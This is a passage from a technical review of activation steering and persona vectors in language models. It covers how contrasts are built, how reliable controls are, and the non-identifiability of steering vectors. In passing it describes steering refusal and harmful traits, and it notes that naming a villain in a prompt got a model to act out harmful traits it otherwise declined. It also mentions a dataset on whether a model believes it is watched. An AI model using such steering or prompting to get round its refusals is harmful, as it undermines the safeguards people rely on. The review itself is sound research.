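Persona vectors use the same questions on both sides, which should keep the two sides from differing in topic, but the judge's filter can reintroduce the difference. Suppose a model refuses to be cruel about medical questions but complies on office politics. After the judge filters out the refusals, the medical questions remain only on the kind side. Dropping a question from both sides whenever the filter removes it from one keeps the topics matched.

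Sorting examples by outcome can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's failures fall mostly in one class, subtracting failures from successes gives roughly the average for "entailment" minus the average for "contradiction". Steering then pushes the model towards a label without improving its reasoning. Taking the first principal component of the differences, a common alternative to averaging, had the same fault. Answer format can matter as much in CAA. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), CAA's standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answers and about zero with reversed ones.

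Role-play is harder to separate from the trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* compares vectors for the same traits extracted from the default assistant and from the model when it is prompted to adopt a persona. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially with the persona, and the changes corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered and how well probes worked. If the positive prompt creates a persona and the negative one does not, the difference of means will mix the trait with the change of persona.

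### Building a cleaner contrast

Wang and colleagues see how to construct contrasts as a central problem in steering, and they try to solve it by building tightly constrained pairs. Their method borrows from the word game Hangman. To get a vector that moves the model from "treasury" to "bank", they ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The positive list is money, finance, teller and account, and the negative list is money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues hold the general subject fixed, so the difference should come from the clues that fit only one of the words.

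GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and the researchers passed them through four filters:

1. A set of fixed rules drops pairs that contain either answer or a near-synonym, that use vague clues such as "thing", or whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks each remaining pair for leaks, balance and fit.
3. A probe tries to tell the positive lists from the negative ones using the model's activations, and pairs that it cannot separate well are dropped.
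4. A comparison of word overlap removes near-duplicates.

About 130 pairs passed, so roughly three-quarters of the candidates failed, even though GPT-4o had written them to a detailed specification. Most persona-vector pipelines check the answers for trait expression and coherence but have no comparable check on whether the two sides of a pair match in other ways.

The filters catch only the differences that someone thought to look for. The probe could even favour flawed pairs, since it can succeed by using an unwanted difference. The rule against near-synonyms also proved unsuitable for behaviours because it removed clues such as "truthful" for honesty, so Wang and colleagues switched it off. Removing every trait word from a contrast may also remove much of the trait.

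They tested vectors for refusal and honesty against CAA on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it showed the target behaviour. Some prompts, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse, called for the behaviour, while others, such as a request to draft a short resignation letter, did not.

| Behaviour and prompts | No steering | CAA | Clue-list vector |
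|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, where appropriate | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Refusal, where inappropriate | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Honest correction, where appropriate | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Honest correction, where inappropriate | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The clue-list vectors had larger effects where the behaviour was appropriate and smaller effects where it was not. Cleaner contrasts may explain this, but the methods also differ in format, and each clue-list vector is an average over three negatives (sycophantic, hedge and sidestep for honesty). Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary.

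In these contrasts, the model only guesses a word from associations, and nobody behaves honestly or dishonestly, yet the resulting vector changes how the model answers people. Vocabulary alone can therefore produce a vector that steers behaviour, and a persona vector extracted from prompts full of trait words might work partly because of those words.

The word experiments also show how much a direction depends on the negative side of the contrast. Wang and colleagues computed separate vectors towards "bank" from "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". The cosines between these vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4, and they were similar for the vectors towards "clinic" and "guilt". Some of the variation comes from the clues, which change along with the negative word. Even so, a researcher who contrasts sycophancy with honesty should not expect the same direction as one who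 contrasts it with bluntness.

### Directions from reasons and from answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, kept the scenarios fixed and changed only which part of the text they averaged over. They studied 20 behavioural patterns from five psychological questionnaires covering conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance, honesty and humility, and impulsivity. Each pattern has two opposed ways of acting. For organisation, these are leaving things loose and improvising, and sorting them first to avoid trouble later. The researchers wanted both options to seem sensible so that the model would not pick one because it was more respectable.

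For each pattern, the researchers used 40 scenarios, each with a written reason and a written action for each of the two ways of acting. They ran these texts through the model and computed two differences of means, which they call Behavioral Mode Axes. One uses activations averaged over the reasons, and the other uses activations averaged over the actions, which serve as the final answers. They then steered the model on new scenarios that offered a choice between the two ways of acting.

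The reason-derived and answer-derived directions had a mean cosine of 0.37 across the 20 patterns. Both came from the same scenarios, layer and pairs of opposed choices, so the difference must be due to the text the researchers averaged over.

In one test scenario, six bags of groceries are mixed up on a kitchen counter and floor. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B chose to organise them. Adding either direction, at the same layer and with the same coefficient, made it leave the groceries in the bags. With the reason-derived direction, the model called this "more spontaneous and flexible" and in keeping with its natural pace. With the answer-derived direction, it said it was "not really in the mood" to unpack and that searching through the bags later was no big deal. The intended trait was a liking for improvisation, but the second reply shows apathy. Liu and colleagues call this trait drift,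 meaning that steering produces the target choice through some other motive.

Other patterns drifted too. The pattern for lack of perseverance is supposed to involve giving up because work is tedious. In a scenario about putting up shelves, both directions made the model stop early. The reason-derived direction led it to complain that the remaining effort was not worth the benefit, whereas the answer-derived direction led it to say that it was no perfectionist and that other people could put up with the flaws. In a scenario about yielding to pressure, the answer-derived direction did not produce the intended choice, and the model declined to help and suggested that the caller ask someone else.

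The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what the directions contained. This separately trained network approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers try to infer what each dictionary entry, or feature, represents from the texts that activate it most. This autoencoder had 131,072 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For organisation, the reason-derived direction aligned with a feature for improvising and adapting as one goes, while the answer-derived direction aligned with a feature for dismissive remarks such as "I don't care."

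This supports the reading of the groceries example, though feature labels are interpretations. Several of the texts that most activated the improvisation feature are about "improv" storytelling shows, so the feature may represent improvisation as a topic as well as a preference for acting spontaneously.

### Wording that comes with the reasons

Claude Opus 4.6, not the model under study, wrote the scenarios, reasons and actions, following detailed rules. A reason had to express a preference, and on the riskier side it could be rejected for phrases such as "I am fine with" or "I do not mind". A reason also could not rest mainly on saving time or effort. An action had to state what the person does without explaining why.

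These rules partly determined the result. The prompt forbade motives in the actions, so a direction extracted from the actions could hardly reflect the intended motive as directly as one extracted from the reasons. The cosine of 0.37 compares directions from two kinds of writing that the researchers had deliberately made different. In the usual persona-vector pipeline, the model writes its own answers, which often mix actions with reasons. Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much drift such answers cause.

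The steered replies also echo the wording. With the reason-derived direction, the model began its reply about the groceries by saying it was "drawn to" leaving them in the bags, a phrase that the generation rules recommend. The test options use similar language, so the model could have copied it from the question instead. Preference language would cancel out if it were equally common on both sides of the extraction pairs, but the automatic check that rejected weaker phrasing applied only to the riskier side, which could leave some imbalance.

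The apathy is harder to attribute to the experimenters' words. Under the rules, Claude could not make the riskier actions lazy, careless or low-effort, and the researchers reviewed the items by hand. The answer-derived direction still led to apathy. The model probably associates leaving a mess with not caring, however the text describes it, and the text gave no other motive for the action. If so, editing the text cannot remove every unintended association from the direction, because the model adds some of its own.

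One useful test would be to have several people or models write the reasons independently, then compare the resulting directions. Another would be to have the target model explain its own choices. This would avoid the experimenters' phrasing, although the model might not report what actually determined its choices.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that a model's descriptions of itself are a poor guide to its choices. They gave the models the original questionnaires and compared the scores with how often the models chose the corresponding option in the scenarios. The average gap was 22.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest was 47.5, for rash behaviour under negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they acted.

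Some of that gap may come from the scales. A model that answers "agree" to every item on a five-point scale scores 75, and if it then picks the matching option every time, its behavioural score is 100, even though it hasn't misdescribed itself. Larger gaps are stronger evidence of misdescription, and a fifth of the comparisons differed by at least 40 points. A trait direction from first-person statements therefore needs a separate test on choices. The reason-derived directions did well on such a test, even though the models' self-reports describe those choices poorly. Averaged over seven models, steering one way raised the share of riskier choices from 21.3% to 82.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 9.6%.

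### How the trait list shapes the geometry

Researchers often extract directions for several traits at once and check whether the directions overlap. The overlap depends partly on which traits the researchers chose and how they worded them, so low overlap doesn't by itself show that each direction is specific to its trait.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three trait lists in three model families. Two of the lists, OCEAN (the Big Five) and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), come from personality testing, and the third is an ad hoc collection. Effective rank measures how many independent dimensions a set of vectors spans, and it is 100% when the vectors do not overlap at all. It was 97% to 99% for OCEAN and MBTI but 85% for the ad hoc list, so independence depended more on the list than on the model.

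This is roughly what we would expect if the vectors follow the definitions. Psychologists designed the Big Five to summarise personality with a few broad, fairly separate dimensions. An ad hoc list is more likely to include traits with related meanings, such as "kind" and "patient", whose prompts will call for similar behaviour. The vectors may therefore be nearly perpendicular because the descriptions are distinct, and be weak evidence of how the model organises personality when nobody supplies a list.

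Other studies of the Big Five disagree about how much the trait directions overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular directions, and *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports mean cosines between traits of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. A mean that close to zero can hide strong overlaps if some cosines are positive and others negative. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found substantial dependence between Big Five directions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) had also concluded that the traits share a space with only a few dimensions. The studies differ in models and methods as well as prompts, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to wording alone. It does show that using a psychometric list does not guarantee independent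 vectors.

Researchers can remove the overlap between trait vectors afterwards by adjusting them so that each is exactly perpendicular to the others. In the comparison of three trait lists, this barely changed behaviour, and Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that steering one trait still changed others.

Liu and colleagues' directions show how definitions can separate neighbouring traits. In most of their trait definitions, they state what the pattern is not about. Their instructions for organisation, for instance, rule out a contrast between effort and no effort, which would come close to productiveness. The directions for organisation and productiveness had a cosine of only 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B, although both traits are facets of conscientiousness. Over all 190 pairs of patterns, the median absolute cosine was 0.13. The exclusions probably contributed to this separation, since the text generator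 was instructed to keep the patterns apart, but the researchers did not extract directions without them for comparison. The risk-taking patterns were less distinct from one another, with cosines from 0.44 to 0.87.

### Adding character names

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's trait vectors with human judgements. In an online quiz, volunteers gave over 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how strongly each pair of traits correlates across characters. They then extracted a vector for each trait from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, calculated how similar each pair of vectors was, and correlated these similarities with the human trait correlations. A result of 1 would mean that the model's vectors reproduce the human pattern exactly, up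 to scale.

They tried three kinds of system prompt. One names only the trait. Another names only a character with an extreme rating on the trait. The third names both, for instance by telling the model that it is Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning.

| Prompt names | Agreement with human structure (220 shared traits) | Usable trait scales (of 402) | Morally loaded scales where the harmful side yielded too few answers (of 54) |
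|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 | 255 | 18 |
| Character only | 0.707 | 310 | 5 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 | 385 | 0 |

With trait-only prompts, the model often failed to act out the harmful side of a scale, and fewer than ten usable answers remained on a third of the morally loaded scales. Adding a villain's name to the prompt made the model comply. A pipeline that uses trait words alone could therefore miss many harmful traits or base their vectors on the mildest examples.

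The higher agreement with human judgements is more ambiguous, because each character has many traits. If the characters whom people rate as most cunning are also cold and ambitious, a "cunning" vector built from their names will also encode coldness and ambition. The human data contain those same correlations, and Geng and colleagues used the same ratings to select the characters. Some of the rise from 0.635 to 0.775 could therefore come from the choice of characters. The trait-only result, though lower, is better evidence that the model itself relates traits much as people do.

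Geng and colleagues also measured how much a trait's vector depends on the characters they name. For each trait, they made up to five vectors, each from a different pair of characters at opposite ends of the scale. Vectors for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors from different traits. (Correlations and cosines are nearly identical for these vectors.) So the vectors do reflect the trait, but a large part of each is specific to its characters. Swapping characters is a bigger change than paraphrasing a prompt, because each character has a different personality.

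The same data offer a check on the earlier calculation that splits each vector into a shared part and a part of its own. With a cosine of 0.595 between individual vectors, that calculation predicts a cosine of

$$\frac{0.595}{\sqrt{0.595 + (1-0.595)/4}} \approx 0.71$$

between one vector and the average of four others. Geng and colleagues found a median of 0.747 and a mean of 0.691. The simple model fits these vectors fairly well, and averaging over characters does cancel much of what is specific to each.

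### Controls, from weakest to strongest

A control direction shows how large an effect to expect from a vector that does not encode the trait. The easiest control to make is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have as large an effect.

Liu and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B and also steered each pattern with directions from other patterns. They measured how much the share of riskier choices changed between the negative and positive steering coefficients.

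| Direction added | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The pattern's own direction | 77.9 |
| Another pattern's, chosen for high alignment | 63.0 |
| Another pattern's, with middling alignment | 28.0 |
| Another pattern's, nearly perpendicular | 42.8 |
| Random | 9.1 |

Random vectors hardly changed the choices, so the large effects did not come from disturbance alone. But this test is easy to pass. A direction for an unrelated pattern, nearly perpendicular to the right one, moved choices more than four times as far as a random vector, so a sensation-seeking direction mislabelled as an organisation direction could have passed. In one scenario, both directions made the model leave its recipes scattered, but with the sensation-seeking direction it described finding them as a treasure hunt. A random vector is also unlike the model's normal activations, as Liu and colleagues point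 out, and the model may respond less to such changes. Another trait's vector is a better control because it comes from the same kind of text.

Shuffling the labels produces a control from the actual extraction data. For each pair, the researcher decides at random which text counts as positive, and then averages the differences as usual:

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i d_i, \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}$$

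Here $d_i$ is the original difference for pair $i$. The average tends towards zero as the number of pairs grows, so the researcher has to scale it up to the length of the original vector. The scaled vector keeps some of the typical variation in the activations but not the consistent difference between the two sides. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this control on seven behaviours in four models and found that CAA vectors did substantially better. CAA vectors also outperformed random vectors and vectors that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as CAA vectors do.

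This result shows that the labels matter and that not just any mixture of these activations would have worked, but the labels may still track something besides the trait. In the first section's toy example, cruel answers were also shorter, and the difference was (4, −3), where the second number reflected length. Random signs cancel both numbers, so the real vector will beat the shuffled one whether its effect comes from cruelty, brevity or both.

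A decoy built in the same way as the real vector is a stricter control, because it keeps a consistent difference between two sets of prompts but removes the difference in concept. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, used one in a study of a preference for owls that passes from model to model through training on number sequences. They made an owl direction by subtracting activations on neutral prompts from activations on owl prompts. They then subtracted a dolphin direction, made the same way, to get an owl–dolphin contrast. For the decoy, they subtracted one dolphin direction from another made with different prompts, so it contained neither owls nor a contrast between animals.

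In the tenth generation of models, trait scores were 11.8 to 14.3 with the owl–dolphin contrast and 11.7 to 12.2 with the decoy. Because the decoy gave similar scores, the positive owl–dolphin scores were not evidence of a hidden preference for owls, though they would have looked like good evidence without the decoy. When used to steer the original model, the owl–dolphin contrast did make it mention owls in every completion at the contrast's most effective layer, while the decoy did so in at most 1.3% of completions.

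For a persona vector, a comparable decoy would subtract the activations for kind answers under one set of kind prompts from those under another set, using the same questions, judge and token positions. It should have the same length as the real vector. Many pipelines already produce the five prompts this requires. The decoy shows how much of a score or steering effect can come from ordinary variation between prompts and from the construction method.

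Even this control misses a confound that always accompanies the trait. If cruel answers are shorter than kind ones, comparing two sets of kind answers will not reproduce the difference in length. Nor will it reproduce the effect of obeying an unusual instruction, if only the cruel answers do so. To test for a suspected confound, the researcher has to build a decoy contrast that includes it but not the trait. One could contrast short kind answers with long ones, or answers given under a strange but harmless instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, with ordinary answers. If the "evil" direction has a high cosine with the pirate direction, or if pirate answers score high on it, part of it probably represents playing an unusual role.

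## Why successful steering does not identify the trait

Researchers usually validate a trait direction by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the trait appears. Feng and colleagues tested ten personality poles this way on held-out questions. The judged score for "outgoing" was 23.2 at a steering coefficient of −1, 45.4 without steering, 85.0 at 1 and 97.7 at 2. Two other judge models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave scores within a point of the original judge's.

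A result like this establishes a causal effect. The researchers changed only the activations at one layer, and the answers shifted in the expected direction, with larger shifts at larger coefficients. If random vectors and decoys of the same length have much smaller effects, the shift comes from something particular to the vector. But many other vectors might have the same effect, and the model may not use any of them when it shows the trait without steering.

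A failed steering test is also ambiguous. At a coefficient of 1, the "dependable" vector raised the score only from 93.5 to 93.7 because the model was already near the top of the scale, but at −1 it lowered the score to 68.9. With the "self-interested" vector, the score reached only 20.8 even at a coefficient of 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but a vector that captured self-interest poorly would give the same result.

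The earlier comparisons suggest that steering is a weak test of what a vector represents. Braun et al. and Moskvoretskii et al. obtained dissimilar vectors that steered about equally well, and the trait drift that Liu et al. describe shows that a vector can produce the target choice through the wrong motive. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this.

### The non-identifiability argument

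A quantity is identifiable if the available observations could determine its value. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a steering vector is not identifiable from the outputs it produces.

Their proof treats the layers after the steered one as approximately linear. If $h$ is the activation and $o(h)$ is the list of logits the model computes from it, then for a small coefficient $\alpha$

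$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$, meaning that adding them does not change the logits. For any such $v_0$ and any number $\beta$,

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv$$

So $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ have the same effect on the output. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors that point in different directions steer identically.

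A two-dimensional example shows how different these vectors can be. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers add them to get the logit gap between a cruel answer and a kind one, so that $J = (1, 1)$. The null space of $J$ consists of multiples of (1, −1), because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

| Vector added | Change in the logit gap | Cosine with (3, 0) |
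|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (5, −2) | 3 | 0.93 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The first and last vectors are perpendicular and equally long, yet no steering test on this gap could distinguish them. They would still behave differently as probes. For example, an activation of (4, 0) has a projection of 4 on the first vector and 0 on the last.

Venkatesh and Kurapath allow the researcher to see the activations at one layer, but they define two vectors as equivalent when the model's outputs match. A difference of means is calculated from activations, so a given set of prompts and answers determines it completely. The theorem concerns only what a researcher can learn by steering with that vector afterwards.

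The paper's second argument involves changing the model's weights. Multiplying all the activations at a layer by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, changes the steering vector but not the outputs. This matters less in practice because researchers normally extract a direction from one model with fixed weights.

### How large the null space is

The proof needs a null space, and a language model may have little or none. A typical model has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 entries in each activation. A matrix with more rows than columns can have full rank, in which case every change to the activation changes some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on effective rank, which counts only the directions with an appreciable effect. On this view, a researcher would not notice the effect of the other directions.

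They put the effective rank at 57 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, so almost all directions would have no visible effect on the output. However, they estimated the null space from the models' activations on 200 prompts and did not compute the Jacobian. Two hundred activations can span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would find an enormous "null space" in any model of this size. The method also measures how much activations vary rather than how they affect the output, and pushing activations along a direction in which they hardly vary in normal use could still change the output sharply.

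The same directions must also be invisible for every prompt, because $J$ changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that if all prompts probe the same part of the output, their null spaces coincide, so adding more prompts doesn't help. They illustrate this case but don't measure whether it holds. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a study of how sensitive behaviour is to changes in a steering vector, gives some reason to doubt that it does, since it describes the Jacobian as varying erratically between inputs. But that description concerns the most sensitive directions, and the least sensitive ones could be more stable.

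A simpler version of the argument avoids these difficulties. Most researchers validate a trait direction with a trait score and never look at all 50,000 logits. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the expected score on test prompt $i$, a vector that gives the change in the score per unit change in each entry of the activation. For a small push, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_i \approx \alpha\, g_i \cdot v$$

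Adding any vector perpendicular to all the $g_i$ leaves every score unchanged. With 100 test prompts, the gradients span at most 100 dimensions, so in Llama-3.1-8B at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions do not affect the scores. If the researcher looks only at the average score, only the average gradient matters, and 4,095 dimensions have no effect. This follows from counting dimensions and requires no assumptions about the model's Jacobian.

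Many different vectors can pass a steering test. Any vector less than 90 degrees from the average gradient raises the average score a little, and a longer vector or a larger coefficient raises it more. Researchers can make the test stricter by fixing the vector's length and requiring a large effect, but more than one direction can still pass.

Both versions apply to small pushes. The error in the linear approximation grows with the square of the coefficient, and a push that takes a trait score from 45 to 98 is probably not small. Two vectors that are equivalent at small coefficients could have different effects at larger ones, for instance if one makes the text incoherent at a lower coefficient than the other. Testing a range of coefficients therefore gives some extra information about the direction, but far too little to determine its thousands of components.

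### Tests with random additions

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extracted a vector for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and one for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. They then added a random vector perpendicular to the trait vector $v$ and steered with the sum. They reasoned that if the random part made no difference, $v$ and the sum were equivalent steering vectors.

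They compared answers to 100 held-out prompts, with ten samples for each. The scores, from 0 to 1, combined word lists (such as formal and informal markers) with sentence length and other features of style. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. An earlier version of the paper gives these results, averaged over ten random vectors. The last two columns show the score from steering with the random vector alone, as a percentage of the score with the trait vector.

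| Trait | Cohen's d, Qwen | Cohen's d, Llama | Random vector alone, Qwen | Random vector alone, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.075 | 0.096 | 100.4% | 96.8% |
| Politeness | 0.092 | 0.085 | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Humour | 0.072 | 0.119 | 100.5% | 95.9% |

The effect sizes are indeed tiny, but their meaning depends on how long the random vector was. In this version, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose its length so that the sum would be about as long as $v$. A perpendicular addition $w$ always makes a vector longer:

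$$\|v + w\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \|w\|^2$$

If the sum is at most 5% longer than $v$, the addition is at most 0.32 times as long as $v$, and the sum has a cosine of at least 0.95 with $v$. In a revision from April 2026, the additions have a length of 1, but the researchers do not report the length of $v$. If $v$ has a length of 10, its cosine with the sum is 0.995. The small effect sizes may therefore show only that slightly changing a vector has little effect on how it steers.

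Random vectors alone scored about as well as vectors extracted to make text formal, polite or funny, probably because the scores barely responded to steering of any kind. It would be very surprising if random vectors really worked as well as extracted ones, since they hardly changed the model's choices in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Venkatesh and Kurapath themselves attribute the percentages above 100 to a ceiling in the scoring, and their figures imply formality scores of around 0.9 out of 1. If an unsteered model also scores about 0.9, the trait vector, the random vector and their sum will all look equivalent. Checking this requires comparing each of them with no steering.

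The researchers also repeated the comparison in four settings: familiar prompts, new topics, new genres such as tweets, and prompts about refusal or ethical dilemmas. Across the 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. They concluded that the vectors remained largely equivalent, but none of the 24 results was below their threshold of 0.2, and seven were above 0.5. Even on familiar prompts, d was between 0.22 and 0.44, several times the values in the table above for the same traits.

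### A test with additions of equal length

The most informative experiment added random vectors of the same length as the trait vector and compared the logits directly. For formality in Qwen, the revised version reports that steering with the trait vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.73, and that adding the random vector moved them by another 40.93, which is 94% as far.

This is hard to reconcile with a large null space. If only 139 of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions affected the output, and a random vector spread its length evenly over all of them, the part in those 139 dimensions would be about

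$$\sqrt{\frac{139}{2048}} \approx 0.26$$

times the vector's full length. Supposing that the trait vector lies within the 139 dimensions and that the model is equally sensitive to all of them, the random addition should have about 26% as much effect as the trait vector. Real models are not equally sensitive to every direction, so this is a rough estimate, but 94% is a long way from it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath reach a different conclusion because they compare adding $w$ to $v$ with replacing $v$ with an unrelated random vector $r$ of the same length. They divide the distance between the logits for $v$ and $v + w$ by the distance between the logits for $v$ and $r$. This ratio was below 1 for every model and trait, so they conclude that perpendicular additions preserve the output better than random vectors do.

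But a ratio below 1 is what we'd expect even if the model has no null space. Going from $v$ to $v + w$ adds one vector of length $\|v\|$. Going from $v$ to $r$ takes away $v$ and adds $r$, and because two random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, the total change has a length of about $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$. If the model responds equally to all directions, the ratio is

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|v - r\|} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

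Qwen's ratios in the revised version are between 0.67 and 0.73, so they are close to what geometry alone would give.

Llama's ratios are lower, which suggests that its output depends less on random directions. The earlier version reports 0.49 for formality. If $v$ and the random vectors change the logits in perpendicular directions, a ratio of 0.49 means that the trait vector moves the logits about 1.8 times as far as a random vector of equal length, so the random vector's effect is not negligible. When the researchers added the perpendicular vector, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 81% to 96% of cases. To interpret that range, we would need to know how often the token stays the same when they add the trait vector to an unsteered model.

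Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a large change in the logits may still leave the trait score unchanged. In their explanation, the part of a random vector that reaches the output changes many words in unrelated ways, without pushing the text consistently towards or away from the trait. This is plausible and fits the version of the argument based on trait scores. However, it implies that the outputs differ in ways the trait score does not measure, which is a weaker claim than that the outputs are the same.

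The revised version also compares the difference of means with a direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which the data vary most. The sign of this axis is arbitrary, so the software may return either $u$ or $-u$. If the PCA direction has a negative cosine with the difference of means, or steers the opposite way, the two may disagree only because of this arbitrary sign. A fair comparison would first choose the sign that gives trait-expressing examples the higher projection.

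The mathematical point still holds despite these objections. A steering test measures a few numbers, and many different vectors can produce the same numbers. The experiments with random additions support this point less well than Venkatesh and Kurapath state, because the additions may have been too small and the scores too insensitive. The vectors from reworded prompts are better evidence, because they did point in different directions and the researchers compared their effects with unsteered answers.

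### Prompts written by different models

The same reasoning applies when researchers change the prompts and find that steering still works. For example, Feng and colleagues compared four prompt writers by applying vectors from their prompts to LLaMA-3-8B. They scored the model on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait.

| Model that wrote the prompts | Mean score |
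|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on one proprietary system. This is fair as a claim about control, since even the vectors from prompts written by the smallest model did better than asking for the trait with a single adjective, which scored 8.39. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot and has only a small model to write the prompts can probably still get a usable vector.

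The differences are not trivial, though. Feng and colleagues call their method's 0.17-point lead over a rival (9.60 against 9.43) significant. Replacing Claude with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowers their method's score by 0.32 points, which puts it below the rival's.

The scores also cannot show that the four sets of prompts produced the same directions. Suppose the prompts from Claude describe an outgoing person as warm and talkative, while those from the smallest Qwen model describe someone loud and assertive. Both resulting vectors could raise the extraversion score, so the benchmark would record a robust effect even if the cosine similarity between them were low. The researchers had already computed the vectors, so comparing them would have taken little more work. High similarity would show that the direction is stable when the prompt writer changes, but not whether it depends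 on the trait descriptions, which were presumably the same for all four writers.

### What averages hide

An average score can also hide failures on particular questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to study this closely, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They extracted CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They then steered the models on each test question at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and each time subtracted the logit of the answer that does not show the trait from the logit of the answer that does. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and defined the question's steerability as its slope. A negative slope means the vector moves the model away from the intended answer.

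Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. In some of these datasets, the questions fell into two clusters, and the vector steered one of them the wrong way.

The layout of the answers was part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues had made A the trait answer as often as B, and Yes as often as No, so a preference for one letter or word should have cancelled out of the vector. Yet the vectors often worked much better when the trait answer had a particular letter or word. Steering worked better towards B in one corrigibility dataset and towards A in one self-awareness dataset.

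An average slope can hide a bias towards one answer letter. Suppose steering moves the logit gap towards the trait answer by 1 because of the trait, and also pushes the model towards B by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when B is the trait answer and −0.5 when A is. The average over a balanced set is 1, which looks like moderate success, although the vector pushes the model the wrong way on half the questions. This pattern could come from a leftover preference for B in the vector, or from a neutral vector acting on a model that is easier to move towards B. The slopes alone do not distinguish these explanations.

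Answer letters and words accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others. Persona vectors come from free text, which has no answer letters, but other features of a question could also make their effects vary. For instance, a sycophancy vector might work well on questions that state the user's opinion and have the opposite effect on those that do not. Researchers would find this only if they reported results for each question.

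Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors work under different instructions. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, they extracted the vector with a plain system prompt, then steered with an added instruction that the model was, or was not, being watched. Vectors that steered well in the original setting generally did so in the altered ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but their effect was weaker on average.

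Tan and colleagues also repeated the extraction under the altered instructions, keeping the questions the same. The more an instruction changed the unsteered model's answers, the less the new vector tended to resemble the old one, with a rank correlation of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. Steering also transferred somewhat less well between settings in which the model behaved differently. They point out that this is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

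Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Since they used one dataset for each behaviour, this could mean that some behaviours are easier to steer or that some datasets are better written. Prompt format is a less likely explanation, because Braun and colleagues later compared seven prompt types and found that the datasets ranked roughly the same with each.

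### Predicting which vectors will steer

More recent work tries to predict steerability from the activations used in the extraction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and half to measure how well it steered. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

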